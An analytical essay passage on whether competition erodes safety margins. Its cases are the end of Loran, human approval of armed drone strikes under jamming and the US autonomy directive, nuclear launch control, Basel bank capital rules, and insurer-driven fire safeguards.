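Neither fallback shrank in response to a competitor gaining by dropping its own. American officials justified closing Loran by citing its cost to taxpayers, the superiority of GPS and a presidential pledge to cut unnecessary programmes. They did not argue that keeping the transmitters would let Russia or China pull ahead. Utilities automated their substations to save labour and run the network better. A utility whose prices a regulator sets may still be under pressure to cut costs, but most American households cannot leave it for a cheaper rival's wires.

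A milder version of the erosion argument fits both cases. Organizations are tempted to cut a rarely used fallback because they can report the saving at once. The temptation exists even without competition, and a government department gave in to it just as a firm would. The remedy is also simpler, because the United States could have kept Loran without persuading any other country to do the same. The cost was too small to weaken the country against a rival.

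Hostile rivals have mostly strengthened the case for keeping fallbacks. Companies that could still work by hand benefited from it during the attack on Ukraine, and the threat of jamming was one reason Britain returned to eLoran. But this pressure usually comes late. The United States closed Loran when few people worried about jamming, and the senators took up manual controls only after hackers had blacked out part of another country.

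Both fallbacks cost money, but they are also easier to keep during a conflict because Loran transmitters do not slow down GPS and a hand-operated breaker does not delay the software that normally controls it. A rule that a person must approve every strike by an armed drone is harder to keep because it slows the drone in combat, and an enemy that jams the drone's radio link can make approval impossible.

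## Human operators in armed drones

The war in Ukraine provides the strongest case for the erosion argument among states. Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS, a Washington think tank. Each army jams the other's drones, and a drone that needs a distant pilot may miss its target because the pilot loses contact. Once software can find and strike a target alone, keeping a human in the loop becomes a retained inefficiency. Some missions fail as a result, but a person decides what the drone attacks.

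### How jamming cuts off the pilot

The most common strike drone is a small first-person-view (FPV) aircraft with a camera and an explosive charge. The pilot watches its video through goggles and steers it into the target by radio. The pilot cannot see where the drone is going if the video stops, and the drone drifts off course or falls if it stops receiving commands.

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency the drone receives on. It has an advantage near the target, where the drone is close to the enemy and far from its pilot. If the drone is 10 kilometres from the pilot's transmitter and 500 metres from a jammer of equal power, the jammer is 20 times closer and its signal arrives about 400 times as strong. Pilots can change frequencies or use relays, but hills and buildings also block the pilot's signal as the drone dives. The link is therefore often weakest in the last few seconds, when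 the pilot needs it most.

Watling and Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's FPV drones did not reach their targets. The rate depended on the part of the front and the pilot's skill, so jamming does not account for all the failures.

Pilots are expensive too. Bondar and Mande report that a first-person-view (FPV) drone strike typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack.

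### What drones now do for themselves

Drones have taken over some of the pilot's work, starting with navigation. A drone can find its way by comparing its camera images with stored images of the ground, which helps where the enemy jams satellite navigation. Bondar and Mande describe navigation aids and automatic target recognition as routine in Ukraine. Recognition software may only draw a box around a vehicle on the pilot's screen and leave the decision to the pilot.

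Many drones can also fly the final approach on their own. The pilot marks a target, and the software tracks it and steers towards it even if the radio link fails. Ukraine used a version of this in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators selected the final groups of targets by hand, but the drones could adjust their course and detonate without a signal from an operator.

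Evidence that drones select their own targets is thinner. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as an autonomous munition that can reportedly find, choose and attack a target with no operator. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2, without a data link, against retreating forces in Libya. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, which its manufacturer disputes.

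Some weapons chose their own targets long before this war. Israel's Harpy has been able to search for enemy radars and attack them without human help since the early 1990s. Radars emit signals, which makes them much easier for a machine to identify than soldiers or trucks.

In an earlier CSIS report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Bondar put the success rate at 10% to 20% for drones flown by hand and 70% to 80% for drones with onboard autonomous navigation. At the middle of each range, an army needs 6.7 drones per hit without autonomous navigation and 1.3 with it. If every flight takes a crew of four, the labor per hit falls from about 27 person-flights to about five. The gain is smaller with Watling and Reynolds's figures, in which 20% to 40% of drones got through. Neither estimate comes from a controlled trial in which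 similar crews attacked similar targets.

An army can get even the larger gain without giving up human approval, because a pilot can choose the target before the drone takes over. The pilot may lose the chance to call off the attack in the last seconds, for instance when a civilian walks into view. Letting the drone choose the target as well helps only if the link fails before the pilot has found one.

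An invented example shows when that last step would help. Suppose 100 drones with human-chosen targets make 75 successful strikes. Another 100 drones choose their own targets and make 80 strikes, but eight of those hit decoys, wrecks or friendly vehicles. That leaves 72 useful strikes, so the army is better off keeping its pilots. If heavier jamming cuts the piloted drones' successful strikes from 75 to 40, the drones that choose their own targets do far better despite their mistakes. How much human approval reduces an army's effectiveness therefore depends on how early the link fails and how often the software is wrong.

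Armies can also keep a pilot in control without a radio link. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries video and commands, and radio noise cannot jam it. The spool adds weight, the fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range. Still, these drones show that an army under heavy jamming may spend more to preserve the pilot's control.

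### What the American directive requires

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which revised a 2012 policy, classes a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A drone that follows a tank its pilot has marked is semi-autonomous, but one sent to attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a type of vehicle does not count as a specific group.

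The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", along with realistic testing and training. It does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or prompt for further input.

Most autonomous weapons that use lethal force also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before troops receive them. Weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attack are exempt if an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. When military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews.

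Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, explains the reasoning in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Commanders already authorise weapons that nobody can recall after launch, such as some guided missiles, so a rule requiring continuous human supervision would exclude weapons that armies have used for decades. In his account, people exercise judgment when they decide to use a weapon for a particular mission. His example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected American ships since 1980. The operator switches it to an automatic mode when too many missiles arrive for a person to track.

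The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) prohibited semi-autonomous drones from choosing new targets after losing contact with their operators, as can happen under jamming. The 2023 revision removed this rule, although a drone designed to choose targets in this way would now count as autonomous and would generally need senior review. The revision also exempts weapons that defend unmanned vehicles from that review, whereas the 2012 exemption covered only the defence of crewed platforms and bases.

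Horowitz cites the war in Ukraine as one reason for the revision, since it showed that electronic warfare can disable remotely piloted weapons. The department also had to review the directive after ten years, and Horowitz does not say why the department dropped the clause on lost contact. The change is consistent with the argument that competition erodes manual fallbacks, but it is weak evidence that the department removed the rule because of pressure from rivals.

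It is also hard to tell how much the directive has restrained anyone. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The group criticises the Pentagon for never defining an appropriate level of judgment. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level varies with the weapon and the setting. Just Security finds no reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but the Pentagon has not said outright that it has none.

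### The dispute with Anthropic and the order to revise the directive

In early 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, over the company's limits on their military use. Department policy required suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models, but Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. The department rejected those limits on 27 February, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). Its actions against the company in February and March included labelling it a supply-chain risk. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls these actions unprecedented and coercive.

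The pressure on Anthropic came from a customer, not from a rival AI company. But a supplier's refusal can preserve human approval only if the customer cannot buy a similar model elsewhere. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs agencies to bring in advanced models from several vendors quickly, to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

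The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. It justifies faster adoption partly by claiming that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". This claim is close to the erosion argument, but the memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

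Politicians disagreed about what the revision should do. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked the Pentagon how it would protect American troops and allies if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment (Gallego, 2026). Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that policy must account for what adversaries are doing, because the United States will have to respond to their new capabilities. A Pentagon official told the same outlet that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive's text does not require this.

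The deadline fell on 3 September 2026. No revised directive appears to have been published by early December, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or finished the work without releasing it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and a memo two months later set 1 October 2027 as the date for its first operational capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). These organisational plans don't show what the command's drones will be allowed to do.

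Congress may turn parts of the directive into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require operators to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, stop them and take manual control, according to the Arms Control Association. In the same draft, the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds, would check the weapons. Manual controls that nobody has tested under jamming might not work when operators need them.

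### Whether human approval is a losing handicap

The argument that requiring human approval is a military disadvantage starts with speed and communications. A person cannot track dozens of incoming missiles, which is why the Phalanx has an automatic mode. Horowitz expects that American forces might have no reliable communications in a war in the western Pacific, so a weapon that needed human approval could be useless. Bondar and Mande add that armies learn by using autonomous weapons in combat. If Russia does so while the United States deliberates, they argue, the gap will grow, and "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". They propose experimenting in exercises the United States controls, so that it can learn without first removing human approval in war.

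Requiring a pilot for each drone also limits the size of an attack, because an army can use only as many drones at once as it has pilots. Without that limit, a commander could launch fifty drones with one order and overwhelm defences that can stop only ten.

Commanders, however, have their own reasons to keep a person involved. The directive lists jamming, decoys and false signals among the things that can make an autonomous weapon fail. Once an enemy learns how the software identifies targets, it can build cheap decoys for the drones to be wasted on. It may also disguise real targets. Human pilots fall for decoys too, but fifty drones with the same software may all make the same mistake.

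Friendly fire harms a drone's own side even more directly. Russian and Ukrainian forces use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so a drone cannot safely identify a side by the shape of a tank. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot ran largely automatically, and its crews had little time to question its output. A force that deploys such a weapon bears much of the loss when it fails, unlike the Swedish shops that refuse cash and leave most of the harm to others.

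These reasons help to explain why some armed forces use less autonomy than their equipment allows. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks with each other. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether each drone attacked. This requirement is a retained inefficiency, since the owner could apparently remove it. But it may last only while the software is less trustworthy than the operator, as the energy company expected of its own human supervisors.

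The case for caution is weaker for attacks on ships, aircraft and radars. Horowitz considers a "cleaner" battlefield more suitable for autonomous weapons because there are fewer civilians and the targets are easier to recognise. He thinks an autonomous tank, which would encounter all kinds of people and vehicles, would need much more human oversight. Competition may therefore lead militaries to drop human approval first at sea and in the air, and much later, if at all, in towns.

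Human approval can also weaken without anyone abolishing it. Bondar and Mande point out that software increasingly combines sensor data, picks targets and assigns weapons to them before a drone takes off. They want the directive to treat such software as a weapon in its own right. Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 American attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds (NOTUS). Each target may have been reviewed for longer than that, because many officers can work at the same time. But someone who approves a long list drawn up by software may lack the time or the information to find its errors. Early in that war American forces struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data, and a person who trusted that label would also have approved the strike.

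So far, the evidence from Ukraine that competition erodes human control is clearer for flying and steering drones than for choosing targets. Armies that let onboard software steer the final approach scored more hits, which gave their enemies reason to copy them. There is no comparable evidence that an army was put at a disadvantage because people still chose its targets, though armies keep much of the relevant data secret.

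### Why nuclear weapons may be different

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was already American policy. Horowitz quotes the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. The Senate committee's draft would write a ban on AI launch decisions into law, but it does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban the use of AI to choose nuclear targets.

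Requiring a human decision probably sacrifices less for nuclear weapons than it would for drones, partly because speed brings less advantage. A country with missiles on hidden submarines can retaliate hours or days after an attack, so it does not need a machine to fire within seconds. Leaders also face a nuclear decision very rarely, if ever, whereas drone crews make thousands of decisions a month, so keeping people available for the nuclear decision costs little. Governments spend heavily on several separate ways to send the order, so they do not depend on one small radio link near an enemy jammer.

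A mistaken launch would also be a catastrophe for the country that made it, since the other side could retaliate. Even a leader who cared only about their own country would therefore have good reason to keep a person involved. In 1983 Soviet satellites wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be false. A system built to respond automatically might have treated it as real.

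Human control still carries a risk because it takes time. Missiles launched from another continent arrive in about half an hour, and those from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. A government that fears losing its leaders and weapons in a first strike has a reason to automate its response. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to order retaliation if an attack killed its leadership, though it reportedly left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker. The statement in Lima also had no means of verification and did not include Russia. It shows that two rivals could agree on a restraint each already had reasons to keep, which is easier than agreeing to give up an advantage.

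### The talks on a treaty

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, under a convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. The talks require consensus, so one country can block an agreement. By 2023 more than 70 countries supported a treaty with bans and restrictions, according to Human Rights Watch. The United States opposed negotiating new law and favoured voluntary commitments.

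The UN set a goal of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Diplomats were still debating draft text in 2025 and met again in Geneva in March 2026. In July, Just Security reported that the main goals remained unmet, partly because governments disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* also notes that international forums have not agreed on a definition.

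Support for a treaty is wide, but it would bind only the countries that joined. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject and only three voted against it, but Russia was one of the three. A treaty without Russia would not bind the army that Ukraine is fighting. Even among members, cheating would be hard to detect. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs an operator's consent may look identical to one that does not, and its owner could switch between the two by changing the software.

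## Bank capital rules agreed across countries

Governments have agreed more successfully on bank capital than on autonomous weapons. Since 1988 the main financial centres have followed common minimum standards called the Basel accords. A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders have at stake. It is a form of redundancy, because a bank could run on much less in an ordinary year. The accords cover most of an international bank's serious rivals, so they are a good test of whether a widely shared mandate can stop competition from eroding a safety margin.

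### Why banks would rather hold less

Suppose a bank has lent out $100 million, of which $94 million came from depositors and other lenders and $6 million from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay $8 million, the bank owes more than it owns and is insolvent. A bank with the same loans and $12 million from shareholders would lose two-thirds of that money but could still repay everyone else. Both banks have lent out their shareholders' money, called capital, rather than keeping it in a vault, and they differ only in how much shareholders can lose before anyone else does.

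Suppose depositors and lenders receive 4% interest and shareholders want a 15% return. Ignoring taxes and running costs, the first bank must charge borrowers 4.66% and the second 5.32%, so the safer bank will lose customers.

Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig argue in *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013) that such calculations exaggerate the cost of capital. Shareholders in a safer bank bear less risk, so they should accept a lower return. If they accepted 10%, the second bank could lend at 4.72%, hardly more than its rival. However, most tax systems favour debt by letting banks deduct interest but not dividends, and lenders who expect a government rescue charge a risky bank too little. Both save the bank money at taxpayers' expense. Since a failing bank can also bring down others, capital benefits society more than it benefits the bank.

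### How the 1988 accord came about

In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not keep up payments on its foreign debt, and other countries soon followed. The nine largest American banks had lent more than twice their capital to developing countries. When the Reagan administration asked Congress for more money for the International Monetary Fund, many members saw the request as a rescue of reckless banks. Congress approved the money in 1983, along with a law that required regulators to make banks hold adequate capital and to press other governments to do the same.

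American banks feared that stricter rules at home would make them lose business abroad. Japanese banks operated with less capital, and by the late 1980s they made more than a third of international loans. American regulators turned to the Bank of England, and in January 1987 the two sides announced a common standard. Any bank with global ambitions needed to operate in New York and London, where regulators could hold it to that standard, so Japan and other countries had good reason to negotiate. The Basel Committee, which then included regulators from 12 countries, completed the accord in July 1988.

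The 1988 Basel Accord required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. A loan to a company counted in full, a home mortgage at half its value, and the debt of most rich countries' governments at zero. A bank with $100 million in company loans and $100 million in mortgages therefore had $150 million of risk-weighted assets and needed $12 million of capital.

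Ethan Kapstein's *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma* (1989) describes the accord as cooperation for a common good. Each regulator wanted safer banks but did not want to put its own banks at a disadvantage, and the debt crisis had shown that one country's weak banks could endanger banks elsewhere. A shared minimum let regulators raise standards together. Kapstein also recognises that American and British pressure got the other countries to agree.

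In *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998), Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argue instead that the agreement was meant to transfer wealth. American politicians had to satisfy voters who were angry about bank rescues and banks that would not accept a disadvantage against foreign competitors. An international rule could satisfy both by shifting costs to Japanese banks. On their account, Japan agreed because exclusion from New York and London would have been worse, not because it expected to benefit.

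The order of events supports Oatley and Nabors' account, since the Americans and British settled their terms first and then presented them to everyone else. The final terms fit it less well. Japanese banks could count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital, a generous concession while Tokyo's stock market was booming. John Wagster found in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996) that Japanese banks' shareholders gained from the events that led to the accord. The concession lost much of its value when Japanese share prices collapsed from 1990, but the negotiators could not have counted on that.

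In both accounts, American banks resisted a rule that applied only to them and accepted one that also applied to their rivals, as the erosion argument predicts. If Oatley and Nabors are right, an agreement between countries may also need a powerful member that can punish those that stay out.

### From Basel I to Basel III

Banks soon learned to meet the 1988 standard with less capital than its drafters intended. A loan to the safest company required as much capital as a loan to the riskiest, so banks had reason to sell the safe loans and keep the risky ones. Unused credit lines of up to a year required no capital, so banks offered lines that lasted 364 days. Basel II, agreed in 2004, let large banks estimate risk weights with their own models. This made the weights more precise but also allowed banks to lower their requirements by choosing favourable assumptions.

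Many banks that needed rescue in 2008 had met the minimum capital requirement shortly beforehand. They had counted as capital some debt that did little to absorb losses while a bank was still operating. Basel III, agreed in 2010, therefore concentrated on common equity, meaning ordinary shares and retained profits.

| Requirement, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Before 2008 | Basel III |
|---|---|---|
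| Common equity | 2%, in effect | 4.5% |
| Tier 1 capital (common equity and similar funding) | 4% | 6% |
| Total capital | 8% | 8% |
| Extra buffer of common equity | None | 2.5% |
| Surcharge on the most important global banks | None | 1% to 3.5% |

With the buffer, an ordinary bank needs common equity of 7%, and a globally important bank needs between 8% and 10.5%. A bank that uses part of the buffer can keep operating but must limit dividends and bonuses. Basel III also set a leverage ratio, which requires Tier 1 capital of at least 3% of a bank's unweighted exposures.

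The last part of Basel III, agreed in 2017, limits how much banks can gain from using their own models. Its output floor prevents the models from reducing a bank's total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what a standard method would give. It also includes a new way to measure market risk, the possible losses on the shares, bonds and derivatives that a bank trades.

### How faithfully members adopted the rules

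The Basel Committee cannot fine anyone, and its standards have no legal force until each member writes them into its own law. Since 2012 it has sent teams of regulators to compare members' rules with the standards and has published the resulting grades. Most members received the top grade, compliant, for their risk-based capital rules, and several corrected their rules during the assessment. In 2014 the United States received the second-highest grade, largely compliant. The European Union was the only member graded materially non-compliant, partly because it exempted many derivatives from a capital charge and reduced requirements for loans to small businesses.

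The EU kept both concessions when it adopted the final rules, despite the publicity. But a country that wanted to undercut the others could have gone much further, and nearly all countries stayed close to the agreed text for years without any threat of punishment.

The grades covered the text of the rules, which is easier to compare than the amount of capital banks held as a result. In 2013 the committee asked 32 large banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. Differences between their models could move a reported capital ratio of 10% by as much as two percentage points in either direction, though most banks were within one point. Two banks could therefore follow the same rule and hold noticeably different amounts of capital against the same risks.

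### Who delayed the final rules

The final rules were due to apply from 2022, but the pandemic delayed them to 2023. In 2023 American regulators proposed a version that would have raised the biggest banks' capital requirements by 19%, and later discussed one that would have raised them by 9%, according to Banking Dive. Neither took effect, and other governments began to wait for the United States.

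Britain had already moved its start date from mid-2025 to January 2026. In January 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, delayed it by another year to allow "greater clarity to emerge" about American plans, and also cited competitiveness and growth. The PRA's *PS1/26* (2026) contains the final British rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027, except for those on banks' own market-risk models, which start a year later.

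The EU applied most of the package on its own schedule, in January 2025, but postponed the market-risk rules twice. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) says the EU first delayed them because the United States had neither adopted these rules nor made clear when it would. By June 2026 the Commission had used up its power to delay, so it proposed three years of relief starting in January 2027. Banks whose requirements would rise under the new rules can apply a multiplier that offsets the increase. The European Parliament and national governments had up to six months to object.

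These delays also reinforced each other. Finadium's *UK regulator consults on Basel 3.1 with FRTB delayed to 2028* recounts how British regulators proposed in July 2025 to postpone the market-risk models, amid American uncertainty and the EU's latest delay. A year later the Commission pointed to delays and departures from the standard in both Britain and the United States. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) gives a milder official reason for the British postponement, which is that going first would create extra work and complexity for banks, a disadvantage of moving alone that is different from losing customers.

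The Commission says it singled out market risk because banks can easily sell trading services across borders, so a London or New York bank competes directly with one in Paris. A Spanish bank's mortgage customers are much less likely to borrow from New York. The EU was willing to apply the rules for ordinary lending before the United States did, and it hesitated only where American banks were close competitors. This is strong evidence that the reach of a mandate matters. But the Commission justified the relief by the risk that European banks would be at a disadvantage, and that justification does not establish that they had lost business.

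### What the United States proposed in 2026

In March 2026 American regulators replaced the earlier plans with three proposals. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026) records the staff's estimate that the proposals, together with changes to the Fed's annual stress tests, would lower common equity requirements by 4.8% for the largest banks and 5.2% for other large banks. These are percentages of the existing requirement, so a bank that had to hold common equity equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets would have to hold about 9.5%.

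The board voted for the proposals with one dissent, from Michael Barr, who had led the 2023 effort as the Fed's vice chair for supervision. Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, counted more than 20 material departures from Basel III that would lower requirements, and feared that they could start a "race to the bottom". He estimated that the proposals, combined with a leverage rule the Fed had already relaxed, would cut Tier 1 requirements for the eight largest banks by 6%, or $60 billion. Those banks hold around 60% of the sector's assets, according to his June speech on the Bank for International Settlements website. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* puts the combined effect of recent and proposed rules at 5.6% to 7.9% of required Tier 1 capital, depending on the type of bank.

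The American proposal departs considerably from the agreement in its treatment of trading models. It has no output floor, and for market risk it uses the standard method as a ceiling. If the standard method gave a requirement of $100 million, a bank whose own model gave $60 million would need $60 million of capital, and a bank whose model gave $120 million would need $100 million.

Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, defended the package on domestic grounds. In *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, Bowman (2026) argued that excessive requirements raise the cost of credit, make banks less competitive and push lending out of banks. She called the departures from Basel modest and pointed out that the largest one makes American rules stricter, because banks could no longer use their own models for credit risk. The proposal would also require more large banks to count unrealised losses on certain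 securities against their capital. Such losses contributed to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

European and British officials repeatedly cited the United States, whereas Bowman did not justify the cuts by pointing to European or British delays, so the pressure came mostly from the United States. In 1987 the United States had used the size of its market to pull other countries towards a stricter standard. Its hesitation after 2023 gave them a reason to wait, and nobody else was powerful enough to punish it for departing from the agreement.

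It is harder to settle whether the cuts remove waste or protection. Fed staff said the chances of bank failures and financial crises could rise, but only by an immaterial amount, and that requirements would probably remain at least as strict as before the pandemic. The surcharge on the largest banks depends partly on their use of short-term funding from other financial firms, which can withdraw it within days. Barr objected to reducing the weight of this factor from about 30% to 20%, because such funding had grown from about 30% to 40% of risk-weighted assets between 2016 and 2024. Staff replied that it had stayed near 20% of total assets. These figures can both be true if total assets grew faster than risk-weighted assets. When another governor asked whether lenders had become more likely to withdraw this funding in a crisis, staff said their analysis of the proposal had not covered the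 question.

The American rules were still not final in early December. *Bowman* (Schroeder, 2026) reported that Bowman expected a vote by the end of the year, and *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) gave the date as 10 December.

Even if the Fed adopts the proposals unchanged, they will reverse only a small part of the tightening that followed the 2008 crisis. The international minimum for common equity rose from 2% to at least 7%, and an American cut of around 5% leaves most of that increase in place. Competition has delayed and trimmed the last round of reforms, but it has not returned banks to 2007 capital levels. But there are signs of further loosening. City AM's *Basel 3.1* reports that in December 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for the Tier 1 capital the British banking system needs from about 14% of risk-weighted assets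 to 13%.

### Lending by companies that are not banks

A rule that covers every bank still leaves out investment funds and specialist mortgage companies, which can make many of the same loans. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018), by Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, measures the effect on American mortgages. The share of new home loans from non-banks nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Banks withdrew most from the places where new regulation affected them most, and non-banks partly filled the gap. The study attributes about 60% of the non-banks' growth to regulation and about 30% to better technology. The 60% includes the effects of lawsuits and closer supervision as well as capital requirements, so capital requirements alone explain less.

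The move of lending from banks to non-bank lenders is the clearest case of customers leaving firms that must keep a safety margin for firms that need not, but it does not show that the margin is useless. If a fund's investors cannot withdraw their money for ten years, they bear its losses and nobody can start a run. Many mortgage companies, however, depend on short-term credit from banks, and American banks have lent more than $1 trillion to non-bank financial firms. Some of the risk that left the banks can therefore return to them when such a borrower fails.

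Bowman wants to lower requirements on mortgages and business loans so that banks win back some of this lending. Regulators could instead extend similar safeguards to non-banks, which would increase the mandate's reach without reducing the margin, but this is difficult because these firms vary so much and often answer to different regulators. Barr also worries about non-banks, but according to Orrick's *Fed Governor Barr issues warning on bank deregulation and nonbank risks* (2026), he thinks looser bank rules may raise lending and profits for a while and make crises more likely later.

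### Capital that no rule requires

Most banks hold more capital than the rules require, which the erosion argument would not predict. This may be because creditors prefer to lend to banks that can absorb losses. In *What Caused the Bank Capital Build-up of the 1990s?* (2008), Mark Flannery and Kasturi Rangan found that large American banks raised their capital far above the minimum during that decade. From 1994, riskier banks held more capital than safer ones, which had not been the case before. Flannery and Rangan attribute the change to creditors, who had become less confident that the government would rescue them. Reint Gropp and Florian Heider reached a compatible result for large American and European banks in *The Determinants of Bank Capital Structure* (2010). Differences in capital depended mostly on the same factors as in other companies, such as size and profitability, and regulation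 was of secondary importance for most banks.

Earlier history also suggests that lenders once insisted that banks hold more capital. Berger, Herring and Szegö show in *The Role of Capital in Financial Institutions* (1995) that shareholders supplied around half of American banks' funding in about 1840 and less than a tenth by the 1940s. Much of that fall came before federal deposit insurance began in the 1930s, so government protection cannot explain all of it. Banks also became more diversified and better able to borrow from each other in an emergency.

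Regulation indirectly accounts for some of today's surplus, because banks want to stay well above the level at which they must restrict dividends. They also build up capital in anticipation of new rules. Coalition Greenwich's *Lower capital requirements set to unleash bank market-making* argues that the largest American banks built up common equity because they feared the 2023 proposal, and that the new proposals free them to use it. Gayed, writing for investors, expects JPMorgan Chase to pay shareholders more as requirements fall. A fall in the big banks' capital ratios in step with the requirements would mean that the rules were keeping those ratios up. If the ratios stay where they are for several years, creditors and markets probably value the extra capital enough to make banks keep it.

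## Sprinklers and data backups required by insurers

Insurers can push firms to keep safeguards by charging less to cover a factory with sprinklers or a company with protected copies of its data, much as creditors can push banks to hold more capital by charging risky banks more. The owner then pays a lower premium every year, even if nothing ever burns or fails. But insurers also compete with each other, and one that requires less of its clients may win business from stricter ones.

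### How a premium changes the sums

In the earlier example, a fallback cost 1% of revenue a year and saved an average of 1.6%, but the savings came only when a rare disaster struck. Suppose every firm insures against that disaster, and the insurer reduces the premium by the full 1.6% of revenue for any firm with the fallback. Such a firm gains a net 0.6% of revenue every year. After ten years without a disaster, a rival without the fallback is behind by 6% of a year's revenue, whereas without insurance it would have been ahead by 10%.

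This works only if the discount is larger than the cost of the fallback. A discount of 0.8% would leave the firm with a reason to drop the fallback. Insurance with no discount would make things worse, because the firm would no longer bear the loss and would gain nothing by preventing it. Economists call this weakened incentive moral hazard. The insurer also has to know that the fallback exists and works, which usually means sending someone to inspect it.

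A company can avoid insurers' requirements by not buying insurance. It then pays for neither the fallback nor the premium, and in most decades it ends up better off than its insured competitors. Insurance therefore protects a precaution best when lenders, customers or the law require every company to buy it.

The discount also reflects only the losses that the policy covers. The more expensive fallback in the earlier example cost 2% of revenue and mostly protected outsiders. Insurance on the firm's own losses would cut the premium by only 1.6%, too little to justify keeping the fallback. If the firm were legally liable for harm to outsiders and also insured against those claims, the discount could reach 4.6%.

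### The mill owners' own insurer

Zachariah Allen had fitted his Rhode Island woollen mill with fire doors and other protection. By 1835, insurers had been raising rates for all mill owners regardless of their record, according to Hagley's *Here's a Vault post for all the savvy shoppers out there*. Allen asked his insurer for a lower premium because his mill was safer, but the insurer refused, leaving him in the position of a firm that pays for a fallback and gets no discount.

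Allen and other mill owners then founded a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders. It would insure only "good risk" factories and return any premiums left at the end of the term, according to *Our history* by FM, the mutual's present-day successor. Owners in other towns set up similar companies, which became known as the factory mutuals.

Edward Atkinson, who ran the Boston company from 1878, left a detailed account in *The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (1900). He had heard that the early mutuals charged three-quarters of what ordinary insurers charged for the same property. In its first two policy years, the Boston company collected about $33,000 for insuring $3.3 million of property, or 1%. Members had to promise to pay up to five times their premium in an emergency, so each could lose money if another member's mill burned. The company never had to call on that promise in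 its first fifty years.

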